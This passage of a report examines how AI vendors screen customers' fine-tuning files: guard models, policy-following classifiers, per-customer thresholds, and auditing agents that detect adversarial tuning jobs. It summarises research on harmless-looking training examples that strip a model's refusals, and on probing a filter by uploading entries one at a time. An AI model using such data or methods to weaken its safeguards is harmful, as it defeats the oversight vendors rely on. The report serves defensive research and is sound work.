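A cheap first stage saves money only if the share of texts it settles is larger than its cost as a fraction of the next stage's cost, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). A guard model easily meets this condition on training files. At the prices Waibl and colleagues reported, checking 5,000 short examples would cost about $4.75 with GPT-5.2 alone and about 15 cents if a guard model settled 98% of them.

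But $4.75 is also small next to the price of many tuning jobs, so a vendor could afford to run the judge on every example. That would catch some of the harmful examples that the cheap classifier misses. The stronger argument for using two stages on training data is that an example counts against the customer only when two different models agree.

### Judging what the model learns to write

A filter could score only the replies that the model will train on and treat everything else as context, including messages with a weight of 0. It could then stop rejecting files from customers who build hate speech detectors.

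A vendor could recognise many classifier-training files without a language model. If all 2,000 replies in a file are either "violent" or "not violent", the tuned model is learning to sort text. Counting the distinct replies would reveal this in a file like Ayala's, assuming its replies were labels. Counterspeech is harder to recognise because each reply is different, so a judge would have to decide whether the reply opposes the hateful message or adds to it.

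The evidence for scoring replies in context is good, though it comes from chat. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of the prompt and the reply with one classifier that reads them together to evaluate the reply. Testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. That is about half the rate, though a rate based on two cases is uncertain. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

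The purpose stated in a user's request can affect how the model behaves after training, as well as whether the filter should accept the example. In tests by Betley's team, insecure code didn't cause broad misbehaviour when the users' requests said it was for educational use. A filter that ignored the requests would treat this version and the original alike.

This change would do little for customers who need the model to write difficult text, such as a publisher of crime fiction or a poison centre that wants detailed answers about overdoses. Vendors would also have to keep checking the prompts for material they refuse to hold, such as child sexual abuse material. Nobody seems to have measured whether training on thousands of abusive prompts with harmless labels makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

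### Classifiers that follow a written policy

A poison centre's data needs a different rule, such as one that allows clinical advice on treating an overdose but not advice on causing one. If the moderation model takes the policy as part of its input, a vendor could write one policy for medicine and another for security without training a classifier for each.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, works this way. OpenAI reports that both sizes of the model had an F1 score of 82.9% on its 2022 moderation test set, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 did slightly better than either size on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests. Special training for this task helped most when the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger model scored 46.3% on that test, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from.

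Newer models handle the policy in different ways:

- *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of risks, including physical health and malicious code, and the operator can redefine any of them in plain language.
- *AdaGuard* (2026) gives a separate verdict for each rule and, in one mode, writes out its reasoning only for the rules it predicts will be hard to apply. This should save a lot on training files, where most examples are plainly acceptable under most rules.
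- *LPG* (2026) analyses the text's intent, picks out the relevant rules, and then gives a short verdict with the numbers of any broken rules.

*LPG* addresses a problem that matters for specialist customers. It reports that models which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on the safety habits from their earlier training. A judge that does this could reject a hospital's file even if the policy contains a carefully written exemption for the hospital.

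Such models apply some exemptions less accurately than others. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) gives F1 scores for scenarios in which different organisations need different rules. Without written reasoning, the model scored 1.00 for language learning, 0.86 for film, 0.81 for an Arabic book publisher and 0.73 for a public prosecutor. The prosecutor's score was one of the two lowest, and that scenario is the closest to a forensic customer's. Turning on reasoning raised the prosecutor's score only to 0.76 and lowered the film score to 0.73. The same model scored 0.91 on a general safety policy without reasoning, so it handles standard rules better than unusual ones.

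*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes replacing the policy text with a library of decided cases. The operator changes the rules by editing the library, without changing the models. A vendor that reversed a wrongful rejection could add the example to the library, so that the next customer with similar data would pass. But the vendor would have to keep customers' text, which conflicts with the privacy promises that attract businesses to these services.

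In all these designs, the vendor would have to write the exemptions, because a customer with harmful plans would write broad ones. The vendor would also need to know when to relax a rule. For new products, OpenAI often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. Doing the same for training data would require counting wrongful rejections, and no vendor publishes such a count.

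### Telling customers which lines failed

Line numbers help both honest customers and abusers, and vendors differ on whether to provide them. Microsoft names the harm categories and sometimes includes a heading for line numbers, while Google gives reasons and positions for some dropped examples. OpenAI's message about text files and AWS's error message include neither reasons nor positions.

Keeping the rejected lines secret makes a lot of extra work for honest customers. The customer who started the forum thread *Fine tuning is almost impossible* resorted to uploading entries one at a time to see which ones OpenAI rejected. The public Moderation API was no help, because it gave the rejected entries scores as low as 0.000064.

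Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because a determined abuser can be as patient as that customer was. It slows such a person down, which helps somewhat if the vendor also notices repeated failed uploads. Otherwise, it may mainly discourage people with less time, most of whom are probably honest.

A vendor could name the flagged lines and their categories but not the scores, so customers would know what to review but not how close each line was to passing. Microsoft's message to Ayala offered only "samples" of the harmful lines for each category. A vendor could also vary the detail by how much of the file is flagged. If 8 lines in 5,000 are flagged, the customer probably made a mistake and should get the line numbers, but if 4,000 are flagged, a list would be of little use to an honest customer.

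If the filter uses an LLM judge, it is safer to send the customer a verdict with the number of the broken rule, as in *LPG*, than the judge's written reasoning. The rule number still gives the customer something to act on.

### Looser thresholds for approved customers

A vendor that has verified a hospital's identity and purpose could raise the hospital's limit on flagged examples, or relax the filter for the categories its work involves. No vendor was found to offer this for text training data.

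Microsoft's fine-tuning thresholds are fixed, but customers can apply for approval to change the filters on finished models if they are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. Extending this process to training data would have helped Ayala's organisation, which already had approval.

OpenAI's customers have also asked for customized moderation. In December 2023, the healthcare customer in *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* wanted to adjust the moderation levels for fine-tuning. In 2026, the customer in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* asked OpenAI to "white list" a model, and a reply, apparently from staff, said to file a support request. The closest thing to an exception is the one reportedly made for reviewed partners who train on images of people.

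If a classifier wrongly flags 7.4% of a hospital's examples, an exception would have to raise the limit to about 9% for the hospital's files to pass reliably. But a 9% limit would also let through a 5,000-example file containing more than 400 truly harmful examples. Safer options are to relax only the violence and self-harm categories, or to combine a modest increase in the limit with a judge that follows a medical policy.

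Approval takes staff time, so vendors tend to reserve it for large accounts. The academics and small firms in the forum threads would probably not qualify. Approval also covers only the customer's intentions, and a trustworthy hospital can still damage a model by accident. The post-training check should therefore stay as strict for approved customers as for everyone else.

### Scoring an example's effect on the model

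Content filters can't catch ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals, so some researchers have tried to score examples directly for that effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who found the effect concentrated in a small part of the data. Harmful requests succeeded more than 70% of the time after training on the 100 harmless-looking examples ranked riskiest, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones.

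*DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by the model's internal activity. It finds the direction in that activity that separates complying from refusing, then measures how far each training reply moves the model along that direction, compared with the end of the prompt. Attacks succeeded far more often on open models from Alibaba and Meta after tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples, while models tuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked stayed safe.

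This would be an awkward reason to reject a file, because the vendor would be turning away innocent examples without being able to point to anything wrong in them. The scores also depend on the model, so the vendor would have to recompute them for each one it offers. It would be better to accept the file unchanged and use the scores to decide how many safety examples to mix into training, though Qi and colleagues found that adding refusals repaired only part of the damage.

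### Auditing the whole file

A check of the whole file isn't subject to the mathematical limit on per-example filters. The simplest version is a set of tools that each look for one problem. *Safactory* (2026) includes an audit tool for training data with 23 checkers for 13 types of risk, from leaked passwords to wrong labels. Most check for recognisable faults in the text, but one has to process the entire dataset at once because it groups the examples statistically to find a set that behaves differently from the rest. A legitimate file can also contain such a set, for instance if a customer merged two sources.

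*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tests a more flexible approach, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the job. It could view examples, request a summary of the whole file, question the model before and after tuning, and run tests for harmful answers. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 jobs, eight harmful and five benign, all of which had gone through OpenAI's service. The table shows the share of audits that caught a harmful job at different false alarm rates on the benign ones.

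| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | With 1% false positives | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Standard test for harmful answers only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| File and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| File, questions, and a test adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
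| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

These rates are per job, so a 1% false positive rate means flagging one in a hundred legitimate customers. A per-example filter with a 1% false positive rate can reject a much larger share of them.

Only the first row is a check a vendor could run before training, and it catches fewer than a quarter of the harmful jobs at 1% false positives. The methods with better results need the finished model, so they could replace the post-training check but not the data filter. The file is still useful at that stage because the auditor can use it to decide which questions to ask. The standard test alone caught 19.4%, while the combination of a test adapted to the file, the file itself and questions caught 47.7%.

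More tools did not always help the auditor. A thorough auditor can get a harmful answer out of an ordinary fine-tuned model, which raises the scores of benign jobs too. With all tools and no false positives allowed, detection fell to 6.2%.

The false positive rates are the weakest part of the study. They come from 100 audits of five benign jobs, so a 1% rate means one mistaken audit. Some of the benign jobs also tended to score as risky. The auditor treated a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information. It gave high risk scores to a model tuned on Kashmiri, which sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and to one tuned on insecure code for teaching. These results suggest that automated auditors could cause problems for the same medical and security customers as the filters do.

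An audit with access to the file and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average tuning job cost $120. Ten pooled audits would cost somewhat more than $10. Newer models may be better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, but the other two models the researchers tried, o3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, did no better overall.

Vendors should not reject jobs on an auditor's score alone. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with 56% detection and 1% false positives would flag about 18 legitimate jobs for each malicious one it caught. A person would have to review the flagged jobs, which is feasible at about 10 per 1,000.

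An auditor might be more useful for files that the per-example filter has already rejected. A customer whose file of abusive comments and one-word labels is rejected waits weeks for a reply from support. For about a dollar, an auditor could examine the whole file, recognise it as a moderation dataset and recommend accepting it. Nobody has tested this, and the result for the protein data suggests that an auditor would sometimes repeat the filter's mistake.
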